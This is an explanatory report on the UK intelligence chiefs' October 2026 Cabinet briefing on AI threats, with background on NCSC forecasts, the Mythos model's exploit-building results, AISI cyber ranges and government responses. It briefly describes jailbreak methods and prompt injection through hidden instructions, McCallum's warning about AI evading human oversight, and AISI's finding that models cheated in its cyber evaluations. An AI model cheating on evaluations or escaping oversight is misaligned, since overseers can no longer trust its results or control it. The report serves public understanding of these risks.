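# The UK intelligence chiefs' Cabinet briefing on AI as a national security threat, October 2026

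## What The Times reported about the October 2026 Cabinet briefing

The Times reported that the heads of Britain's three intelligence agencies briefed the Cabinet, made up of the Prime Minister and senior ministers, in October 2026 on how hostile states, terrorists and extremists could exploit artificial intelligence (AI). Ken McCallum runs MI5, which counters terrorism, espionage and sabotage inside the UK. Blaise Metreweli runs MI6, which gathers intelligence abroad, and Anne Keast-Butler runs GCHQ, the signals intelligence and cyber agency. McCallum reportedly told the ministers that AI was the most important thing for them to think about.

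Much of the worry about AI and security concerns general-purpose models. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text and code, after which they can answer questions, write software or work through a long task with little supervision. The same model can help both a bank's engineers and a thief find a flaw in the bank's software.

The ministers who heard the warning served in a government that Andy Burnham had formed only months earlier, in July 2026. The AI minister attends its Cabinet meetings, according to Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet*.

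Little else is public. No outlet besides The Times appears to have done its own reporting on the briefing. No Downing Street readout (the short summary that the Prime Minister's spokespeople often give journalists after Cabinet) has surfaced, though one may exist. As far as is known, no minister or agency has confirmed, denied or added to the story. By contrast, Downing Street did give a readout in April 2023, when Jeremy Fleming, then GCHQ's director, spoke to the Cabinet about AI, as McGrath (2023) reported in *GCHQ chief warns ministers at Cabinet meeting of AI risks*.

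The date of the October meeting is uncertain. Cabinet usually meets on a Tuesday, and McCallum gave MI5's annual public speech on Tuesday 13 October, so the private briefing could have come before the speech, after it or on the same day.

A single newspaper's account of a private meeting can be trusted fairly well on whether the briefing happened, since more than twenty people normally sit around the Cabinet table and Downing Street could easily have denied an invented visit by three spy chiefs. McCallum's remark is less certain, because it reached the public second-hand and a small change of wording would alter its meaning a great deal. "The most important thing" might mean the gravest threat to national security, or the subject that most needs ministers' attention across the whole of government, including AI's benefits. McCallum may also have said it to get a busy room to listen. On any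 of these readings, it is a judgement about priorities that no intelligence report could prove right or wrong.

The account leaves out details that matter more than the remark. Nobody outside the room knows what evidence the chiefs showed, if any. They may have described real plots and intrusions, laboratory test results, or only what they expect to happen. Nobody outside the room knows which AI models they discussed either, and models that anyone can download call for a different response from models that a company can switch off.

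The Times also did not report any likelihoods. British intelligence analysts have a fixed scale for these, on which "likely" means roughly 55 to 75 per cent and "realistic possibility" roughly 40 to 50, so that ministers do not have to guess what the terms mean. It is not known whether the chiefs used this scale, or whether the Cabinet decided anything afterwards or only listened, as it often does with briefings.

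### The three agencies and their heads

The Security Service Act 1989 makes MI5, formally the Security Service, responsible for protecting national security, particularly against espionage, terrorism, sabotage and the agents of foreign powers. MI5 investigates people but relies on the police to arrest them. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) identifies McCallum as MI5's director general. He has held the post since 2020. The Home Secretary answers for MI5 in Parliament.

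The Secret Intelligence Service, or MI6, works abroad, mainly through human sources, meaning people with access to secrets who agree to pass them on. Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, it deals with the "actions or intentions" of people outside the British Islands, which are the UK, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man. Metreweli became head of MI6 in autumn 2025, and CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* names her as its head in December 2026.

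GCHQ, the Government Communications Headquarters, intercepts and analyses communications and other electronic signals. Its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), helps UK companies, public bodies and individuals protect themselves against cyberattacks. Keast-Butler has led GCHQ since 2023. The Foreign Secretary is responsible for both GCHQ and MI6.

This division of labour suggests roughly what each agency would know about. MI6 and GCHQ would follow a foreign government's plans for AI, MI5 would deal with someone in Britain who asks a chatbot about explosives, and the NCSC would see an attack on a hospital's network. But this is only an inference. Apart from McCallum's one remark, nothing has emerged about what each of the three said.

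### How intelligence normally reaches ministers

Most secret intelligence never reaches the full Cabinet. The agencies send individual reports to the departments that need them, and the Foreign Secretary or Home Secretary sees some of these directly. Larger questions go through a slower process. Analysts in the Joint Intelligence Organisation, part of the Cabinet Office, draft an assessment that combines the agencies' reporting with diplomatic cables, military information and public sources. Specialists from across government then critique the draft. The Joint Intelligence Committee, a body of senior officials that dates from 1936 and includes the three agency heads, approves the important assessments and sends them to the Prime Minister and other ministers. This process is meant to ensure that no single agency's view reaches a minister unchallenged.

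Ministers then discuss the response in the National Security Council, which David Cameron created in 2010. The Prime Minister chairs it, a handful of senior ministers belong to it, and the agency heads attend when needed. A parallel group of top officials prepares for its meetings. In the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2025), Matthew Collins, a deputy national security adviser, said that he or the other deputy chaired that group. That was under Keir Starmer's government, and Burnham may have changed it.

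An exchange at the same hearing might help explain why the chiefs would want to brief the full Cabinet. The committee's chair asked who was in overall charge of national security policy, and Pat McFadden, then a Cabinet Office minister, said it was the Prime Minister. When the chair pressed for one responsible person below that, McFadden named the Defence, Foreign and Home Secretaries and said the responsibilities ran across several departments. AI involves even more departments, because the ministers for health, energy and transport all oversee systems that an attacker might target. Most of these ministers have no regular seat on the National Security Council, but a briefing to the full Cabinet reaches them all at once. That is a plausible reason for holding one, though nobody has said publicly that it was the reason.

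Such meetings appear to be rare, although there is no public log of who addresses the Cabinet, so it is impossible to say exactly how rare. All three heads ordinarily attend the National Security Council instead, and in 2023 the reported AI briefing came from GCHQ's director alone. Joint appearances are rare even before Parliament, where the three heads of the day first gave evidence together in public in November 2013. Bringing all three to Cabinet for one subject suggests that the Prime Minister, who controls the agenda, wanted every minister to take it seriously, but it is much weaker evidence of how serious the threat is.

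Agencies share secrets with those who need them, and a chief is likely to reveal less about sources to a larger audience. The October briefing was therefore probably more general than what the National Security Council hears.

Lord Butler's 2004 review of the intelligence on Iraq's weapons raised an earlier concern about spoken briefings. It found that the Cabinet had discussed Iraq many times before the war, relying mostly on what a few ministers told it. Officials had written good papers, but the Cabinet did not discuss them. Butler thought this made it much harder for ministers outside the inner circle to contribute their own judgement. It is also not known whether Burnham's ministers had anything in writing about AI.

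### Why the record stays closed

Cabinet ministers may argue freely in private, but must then defend the decision in public or resign. This works only if their arguments stay private, as the Ministerial Code, the Prime Minister's rules of conduct for ministers, requires. The Official Secrets Act 1989 also makes damaging disclosures about intelligence a crime.

Leaks happen anyway. In 2019 Theresa May sacked Gavin Williamson as Defence Secretary over a leak from the National Security Council about the Chinese company Huawei, though he denied being the source. Such cases give anyone who talks to a reporter about an intelligence briefing good reason to say little and stay anonymous. People giving an authorised briefing don't run that risk, but the government chooses what they include, so in both cases the public learns only part of what was said.

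The official minutes will not supply the missing details soon. Under the amended Public Records Act 1958, departments must transfer historically important papers to the National Archives within 20 years, which means by 2046 for an October 2026 meeting. Departments can keep papers longer with permission, and they routinely do so with intelligence material.

A freedom-of-information request would almost certainly fail. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 does not apply to MI5, MI6 or GCHQ. Someone could ask the Cabinet Office instead, but section 23 exempts any information that came from the agencies, directly or indirectly, or that relates to them. This exemption is absolute, so the Cabinet Office need not weigh the public interest in disclosure. It can also refuse to confirm that it holds anything.

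Cabinet minutes on other subjects have a weaker exemption, which takes the public interest into account, but governments have still fought to keep them closed. In 2009 a tribunal ordered the release of minutes from two Cabinet meetings in March 2003 about the legality of invading Iraq. Jack Straw, then Justice Secretary, vetoed the order. The 2016 report of Sir John Chilcot's inquiry into the war quoted Cabinet minutes from that period.

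The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of nine parliamentarians, can question the chiefs about AI in secret. The committee (2026) says it sets its own agenda, takes evidence from ministers and the heads of the agencies, and routinely sees highly classified material. Its members are bound by the same part of the Official Secrets Act as the agencies' staff, which makes any unauthorised disclosure about intelligence an offence, even if it does no damage. The committee publishes reports, but the Prime Minister can have sensitive passages removed first, so the public might read very little about the chiefs' evidence even if the committee could test it thoroughly.

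### Misuse and loss of control

Warnings about AI tend to mix two kinds of harm. Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, such as a hacker who has a model write malicious code or an extremist group that has one produce its propaganda. Loss of control is harm done by an AI system that acts outside human oversight. For example, a company might tell an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to test the company's own network, and the agent might break into somebody else's. No one intended the break-in, and there may be no culprit to arrest.

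The government uses both terms, "misuse" and "loss of control". In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, Home Office minister Hanson (2025) said that AI's "misuse or loss of control poses serious risks". The question was about a speech in which McCallum had raised the danger of loss of control. A House of Lords Library briefing quotes his description of that danger as "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control".

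The October briefing, as The Times reported it, was about misuse, specifically what AI would let hostile states, terrorists and extremists do. It is not known whether the chiefs also discussed loss of control. The two can overlap, for example if a foreign state's hackers release an AI agent and it spreads far beyond the target they chose.

The distinction affects how much weight to give the speakers' authority. Misuse leaves evidence that intelligence agencies exist to find, such as messages, payments, seized laptops and intercepted orders, so a warning about it from McCallum, Metreweli and Keast-Butler could rest on information no outsider has seen. For loss of control, much of the best evidence comes from the companies that build the models and from bodies that test them, such as the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), so the three chiefs have less of an advantage over outsiders.

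Researchers also measure misuse by "uplift", the increase in what a person or group can do with AI compared with their other tools. A terrorist gains almost nothing if a chatbot provides what a search engine would have found in ten minutes, but gains a lot from patient, correct help with a step that amateurs used to fail at. Evidence that hostile groups are using AI does not show which of these is happening.

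## 2023 to 2025: the agencies' first warnings to ministers about AI

On 18 April 2023, Jeremy Fleming, then GCHQ's director, and Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, briefed Rishi Sunak's Cabinet on AI. McLean had been in her job for less than three weeks. ChatGPT, the chatbot that got the public talking about AI, had been released less than five months earlier.

Downing Street described the meeting the same day. Fleming spoke about AI's "potential applications and risks", McGrath reported. The only risk officials named was "things like disinformation", a phrase that suggests he probably raised others too. The benefits got at least as much attention. Ministers agreed that AI could be transformative, and that regulation should keep people safe without holding back innovation. Sunak ended by saying that AI was so important to the economy and national security that few policies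 in the coming years might matter more.

A journalist asked whether ministers had considered a threat to humanity's existence. Sunak's spokesman replied that the government was well aware of the risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) and that the science ministry was leading on the issue. Two and a half years later, the head of MI5 raised a version of that risk.

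In 2026 the heads of all three agencies spoke, their subject was much wider than disinformation, and nobody has reported that a scientist joined them. The comparison with 2023 is limited because the 2023 account comes from an official readout and the 2026 account from a newspaper. A readout contains only what the government chooses to publish, so Fleming may have told ministers far worse things in private. McCallum reportedly said that AI was the most important thing for ministers to think about. Sunak had said nearly the same to an earlier Cabinet, though about policy in general.

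### Bombs, propaganda and elections

McCallum gave a broader warning in October 2023, alongside Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI. They said terrorists and hostile states could use AI to help build bombs, spread propaganda and disrupt elections. McCallum added that people could get around the safeguards developers had built into their models.

He was right about the models of the time. Developers trained chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but this training did not erase what the models had already learned about explosives, for example. A request in an unexpected form could still draw it out, and users had found that asking a chatbot to play a character sometimes worked. In July 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere automated the search for ways around the training. Their program looked for strings of apparent gibberish that made a model comply when added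 to a harmful request. Strings that worked on small, freely available models often worked on commercial chatbots too. In May 2024 the British government's testers reported that every model they tried was highly vulnerable to even basic tricks.

Getting past a chatbot's safeguards does not necessarily make someone more able to build a bomb, though. McCallum and Wray were describing what might happen, and there was no public example of anyone building a bomb with a chatbot's help. Britain's general election of July 2024 soon tested their warning about elections. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, found that only a small number of AI fakes spread widely, and found no evidence that these changed the result.

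### The AI Safety Institute's new name

The government's testers worked for the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak had launched in November 2023. It grew out of a taskforce that the government had announced shortly before Fleming's briefing. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Technology Secretary in Keir Starmer's government, renamed it the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference.

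According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would study how AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would research criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

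People disagreed about whether this changed the institute's work. Kyle said in the announcement that the work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Kyle's written statement to Parliament ten days later, *AI Security Institute* (2025), repeated that security had always been the team's priority. But Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that the institute would drop its work on bias, free speech and "the risks of AI" to focus on cybersecurity and crime. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) criticised the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's scientists as a move towards using frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, in defence and national security.

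Kyle's account is mostly right, but the institute's early plans had listed AI's effects on society alongside misuse and autonomous systems, so ruling out bias did narrow its remit, at least on paper. Computing's claim about the risks of AI itself went too far. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) cited a warning from an international report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that harm might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Loss of control therefore stayed on the institute's list under the new name. Kyle also told Onwurah that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had shown "a clear upward trend" over 18 months, but gave no figures.

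The change brought the AI Security Institute closer to the security agencies, since Kyle told it to build on the NCSC's expertise and work with the national security community. The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office.

### The NCSC's forecast to 2027

The NCSC gave the most precise warning of these years. In January 2024 its analysts judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years (quoted in ISMS.online's *Where AI Threats Are Heading and What to Do About Them*). The NCSC followed this with *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* on 7 May 2025. Pat McFadden, then a Cabinet Office minister, launched it at the centre's annual conference, so at least one member of the Cabinet knew the argument long before October 2026.

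The analysts drew on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources. Their forecast covered only break-ins to computer systems. It left out influence operations, including the disinformation that Fleming had raised.

The NCSC expressed its judgements using the British intelligence scale for likelihood, which has seven terms. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives approximate percentages for these terms, and this report shows them beside the NCSC's judgements.

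| Term | Probability | What the NCSC judged in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | (Not used) |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Attackers develop fully automated advanced cyberattacks by 2027 |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences do not improve or improve too slowly |
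| Likely | 55–75% | Capable open-source models make it easier to build similar models and tools |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | More states and other groups gain AI tools for breaking into systems |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% | AI keeps making parts of a cyber intrusion more effective, so threats grow more frequent and intense |

In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski quizzed readers on what numbers they would put on such phrases, and "realistic possibility" produced the widest spread of answers. Officials still prefer words because "45 per cent" would suggest a calculation that nobody has done. Analysts can add a separate confidence rating of high, moderate or low, which reflects how good the evidence is and how easily the judgement might change. The NCSC published no such ratings with its forecast, though it warned that technical surprise was likely.

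The analysts expected AI to improve existing methods of attack rather than create new ones. Hackers were almost certainly already using it to research victims, write deceptive messages, produce basic malware and sort through stolen data. AI would probably make the biggest difference by helping them find vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. When a software company announces a flaw, attackers try to exploit it before users install the fix. The time between announcement and attack had already shrunk to days, and AI would almost certainly shorten it further. Skilled groups would also get better at finding "zero-days", flaws that have no fix yet.

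In the near term, only states with enough money, data and expertise would get the most out of AI. Other groups would adapt models they could buy or download. The NCSC thought that skilled criminals would work around the safeguards on commercial models and rent out the resulting tools, which would improve novices' abilities "from a low base". Companies were also creating a weakness by connecting AI to their internal systems. For example, an attacker could hide instructions in a document, and an AI system that read the document might follow them.

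### What 2026 bore out

The forecast runs to 2027, so it is too early to assess all of it. The judgement about vulnerabilities has held up best. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that by November 2026 large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month. The analysts had also predicted that AI would not produce new ways to attack, and Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that it had not.

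The predicted growth in attacks is harder to confirm. Martin reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise along with the number of known flaws. This may be partly because defenders have the same tools as attackers. An NCSC official said in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* that government staff were finding vulnerabilities that would once have taken weeks or months to find.

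The NCSC's judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely" by 2027 now looks the weakest. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can finish alone. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded both trends. Expert Insights reported that the best models could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks without help. Such networks are easier targets than well-defended ones, so this does not amount to the advanced attack the NCSC had in mind. "Unlikely" also means about one chance in three or four, so a single advanced attack would not prove the analysts wrong. Still, they made the estimate before most of this progress, and it was probably too low.

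The NCSC revised its view before 2027, publishing a successor, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), in November 2026. It looks ahead to 2028. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. This warning is not directly comparable with the "realistic possibility" of 2025, although it sounds much firmer, because the earlier judgement was about systems becoming more vulnerable rather than about attacks.

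### McCallum's speech of October 2025

On 16 October 2025 McCallum gave MI5's annual public speech at its London headquarters. He discussed AI last among the threats, after terrorism, Russia, Iran and China. He said that would-be terrorists were already trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and scouting targets, and that states were using it to manipulate elections and improve their cyberattacks (McCallum 2025, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*).

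He gave no case or figure for any of this, so listeners had to take it on trust. Elsewhere in the speech he gave several figures: a 35 per cent rise in a year in the number of people MI5 was investigating over state threats, more than twenty potentially lethal plots backed by Iran in the same period, and 19 late-stage terrorist plots stopped since the start of 2020. The AI cases may have been too secret to count in public, or they may be hard to count because AI helps with one part of a plot and MI5 counts whole plots. The most specific examples in the AI passage were of MI5's own use of the technology, to find the one photograph with a gun in it or the phrase in a mass of messages that reveals a murder plot.

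McCallum then turned to AI systems that might escape human control. He called this a potential future risk, but said he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" and described himself as, on the whole, a tech optimist. He argued that AI might never "mean" harm but could still cause it, so MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute should already be thinking about the risk. He did not say how likely such an escape was or when it might happen.

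Some news reports were less careful. McCallum had said that terrorists "try to" harness AI, but a Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal (2025) said they employed it. The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025) opened by saying that British spies had begun work on rogue AI, whereas McCallum had spoken of "thinking deeply" and added that "We're on the case". Anyone can check these small changes against the speech, but the remark The Times attributed to him a year later can't be checked in this way.

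### From future risk to present threat

The list of risks grew over these years, but the agencies were not always the first to warn of new ones. Kyle named biological weapons as a concern for the AI Security Institute in February 2025. McCallum mentioned only "weapons research" that October, and a year later he said that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026).

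The agencies' language also became firmer, first on cyberattacks and later on terrorism. In 2023 Fleming's briefing was about AI's potential, and McCallum and Wray talked about what it could do. By January 2024 the NCSC was saying that hackers of every kind already used AI. In 2025 McCallum said that terrorists "already try to" use it. *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he said they were already exploiting AI to improve their ability to carry out attacks. Outsiders can check much of the cyber warning against patches, test results and a dated forecast. The agencies have published nothing comparable on terrorism, so it is hard to tell whether the firmer wording there reflects more cases or more concern.

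Not every official grew steadily more alarmed. In April 2026 Horne told Sky News that he did not consider AI a national security threat at present, because the new models exposed more flaws but found no new kinds of attack, according to Radio Royal's *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*. In November he repeated that the flaws were old but was much more pessimistic, saying that attackers could now find and exploit them on such a scale that Britain faced a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents.

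## January to August 2026: AI models become able to find and exploit software flaws

The flaws that Horne described are mostly ordinary mistakes. A large program contains millions of lines of code, and some of them do something their author never intended when they receive unusual input. Usually the program crashes, but a few of these mistakes, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider read private data or take over the machine.

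### From flaw to attack to patch

People look for vulnerabilities by reading the code for mistakes, or by running the program on strange input to see what breaks. They then have to work out why it broke and learn to trigger the problem on demand. That alone rarely gives them control of the machine, because modern software has several layers of protection. To get past those, they need an "exploit", a piece of code that uses the flaw, often in combination with others. Few people can write a good one, and it has often taken them weeks.

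An honest finder reports the flaw privately to the people who maintain the software. The maintainers check that the flaw is real, write a patch, test that it breaks nothing else, and publish it. According to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, the finder usually keeps the details private for 90 days or, if a patch comes out sooner, for about 45 days after the patch. The delay gives users time to install the patch.

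AI can speed up most of this work. A model can read far more code than a person can, pursue many ideas at once, and draft patches as well as exploits. It helps much less with the last step, installing the patches, because a hospital, for example, still has to find a time to switch off its machines and update them.

Defenders and attackers both need to find and exploit flaws. A company's security team may even write an exploit to prove to managers that a flaw is serious, so it would be hard to build a model that helped the team but not a thief. Defenders have some advantages, since they can see their own code and one patch can protect millions of users. But an attacker needs only one flaw, on one machine whose owner has not updated it. The patch even helps the attacker, because it shows roughly where the flaw was.

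Users once had more time to install patches. The WannaCry malware, which disrupted hospitals across England in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used, according to *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, which found that 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit.

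### Mythos and the backlog of unpatched flaws

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not put it on general release. Anthropic said that in a few weeks Mythos had found thousands of software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

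Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, later gave Mythos 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser to measure how quickly it could turn a patch into an attack. Mythos triggered 14 of the flaws, 13 of them within 40 minutes, and built working exploits for eight in about 12 hours. Firefox releases fixes faster than most software, but its fixes were still public for a median of 19 days before the version containing them reached users.

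They then tried 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. Mythos produced eight exploits that took full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos could trigger 13 of those, and took full control using one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely".

These results come from a company testing its own product, and the Firefox test used only one component of the browser. A real attacker would also have to choose a target, get the exploit onto it and avoid detection. But the experiment shows a very large change in the step that used to give defenders the most time.

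Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Mythos to look for software flaws. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the project began with twelve large technology partners and later took in about 150 more organisations. In the first month, participants found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

Fixing the flaws went much more slowly than finding them. Anthropic said that by 22 May it had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 that had been patched (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes, or 0.8 per cent of the findings, which implies a total of about 26,000. Fewer than one in ten findings had reached the software's maintainers, because humans still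 had to check each one first.

Attackers could not necessarily use the other 99 per cent. Some findings will turn out to be trivial or wrong, and an unpublished flaw is fairly safe until someone else finds it. But a second model of similar ability might find the same flaws, and its owner might not report them.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". He found the low number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

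He may be right about finding flaws. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released to the public, triggered 11 of the 18 Firefox flaws, while Mythos triggered 14. But Opus 4.8 built only two exploits, compared with Mythos's eight. This fits the explanation in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) that Anthropic's main concern was Mythos's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

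### What AISI measured

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos independently, so its results are a better guide than Anthropic's own. In its simpler tests, a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the best models completed just over 10 per cent of the apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and half by the end of 2025. No model could complete any expert-level task before April 2025, but Mythos completed 73 per cent of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026.

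A real attack requires many such steps in the right order, so AISI also built "cyber ranges", simulated networks with flaws in them. In one, The Last Ones, the model starts with a foothold in a company's network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

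Mythos was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It got stuck on Cooling Tower, but in May the AI Security Institute reported that a later version had completed it in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so.

Other models soon caught up. In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), updated on 12 August, put Kimi K3 well behind the best American models. By then four publicly released models had finished The Last Ones. These appear to be the latest range scores AISI had published by late November.

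| Model | Result published | Average steps completed on The Last Ones (of 32) | Attempts that took over the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | May 2026 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July–August 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
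| Most capable US models | July–August 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

AISI uses the simpler tests to estimate how long a task models can finish alone. It defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need, then works out the length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from autumn 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

The figure depends heavily on how much computing the testers allow. AISI normally stops a model after 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes, to compare new models with old ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July, found that with this limit the best models could handle tasks of about two hours. With 50 million tokens they could handle tasks of about 14 hours, and the trend over the previous year was around 60 per cent steeper. An attacker with money would not stop at AISI's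 limit, so the larger figure is probably more relevant.

It is also the less reliable one. In May the longest task in the set took an expert 12 hours, so an estimate of 14 hours involves some extrapolation. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six every time, so the set had become too easy to show the limit of what it could do. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest. In July it said it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which could inflate scores if it went unnoticed. The upward trend is still hard to doubt, because separate tests of general software work by the research group METR imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, close to AISI's 4.7.

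The companies that run the most capable models can monitor customers and ban them, but nobody can do this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Users can often remove its safeguards too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the best open-weight models did about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with the closed model Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far.

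### Ministers write to business

Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, wrote to Britain's business leaders on 15 April, eight days after Anthropic's announcement. In their letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), they said that the most serious cyberattacks had relied on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that AI was starting to do the work of those experts. They said that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model it had tested. They also said that AI's capabilities were doubling every four months. AISI's figure was 4.7 months, and they did not mention that it came from one set of cyber tasks.

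Their requests were modest. They asked boards to discuss cyber security regularly and rehearse their response to a serious attack. They asked companies to get Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections, and sign up to a free NCSC service that warns them of possible attacks. Horne made a similar appeal in the Financial Times, as techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) noted.

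The following week the communications regulator, Ofcom, wrote to companies that run essential services, saying that AISI had found Mythos "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. Ministers had used the word "substantially". AISI's own account fell between the two, describing continued improvement on the simpler tests and significant improvement on the simulated networks.

Jarvis went further on 22 April in Glasgow at CYBERUK, the NCSC's annual conference, saying that "we cannot fight a machine-speed threat with human-speed bureaucracy". In *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Jarvis (2026) announced £90 million for cyber resilience, with practical help for small and medium-sized businesses. He also promised a pledge that would commit large organisations to making security a board responsibility and requiring Cyber Essentials from their suppliers.

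He told the AI companies that selling security software was not enough, and that he wanted them to work with the government to build AI defences for the country's most critical networks. These defences would find and fix flaws on their own, faster than people could. He gave no date for building them.

Jarvis called the security of British businesses a matter of national security in the same month that Horne said AI was not yet a national security threat. The statements are compatible because most of Jarvis's evidence was about cyberattacks in general. The NCSC had handled more than 200 nationally significant incidents in the previous year, over twice as many as the year before, all before Mythos existed.

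### Keast-Butler at Bletchley Park

GCHQ's director, Keast-Butler, gave the agency's first annual lecture on 27 May at Bletchley Park, its wartime home. She called AI "an unstoppable force with great opportunity" and added that it was also a force with risks. CyberScoop's headline quoted only the words "unstoppable force": *UK spy chief labels AI ‘unstoppable force’ with offensive, defensive ramifications*.

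Fortune's *The U.K.’s top spy says the window to stay ahead of China* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in its headline and opening that she had warned that the window to stay ahead of China and Russia was closing. In the full text, published in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026), she said there was "a narrowing window for the UK and our allies to stay ahead" in technology and data, without naming a rival. Three sentences later she called China "a tech superpower". Fortune was probably right that she meant China, and may have been right about Russia, but she did not say how large the lead was or how she knew it was shrinking.

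She said GCHQ had drawn up a blueprint in the previous few months for a national cyber defence system that would use AI agents to respond at machine speed. This was apparently the same project Jarvis had described. GCHQ was also using AI to translate foreign languages and search large amounts of data. She wanted cyber security to become "ten times more urgent" for everyone else, and suggested that people at home switch from passwords to passkeys, which let them log in with a device they own.

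### The Five Eyes statement

On 22 June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning to business leaders. Six officials signed Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026):

- Richard Horne, for the NCSC
- Stephanie Crowe, for the Australian Cyber Security Centre
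- Rajiv Gupta, for the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security
- Catriona Robinson, for New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre
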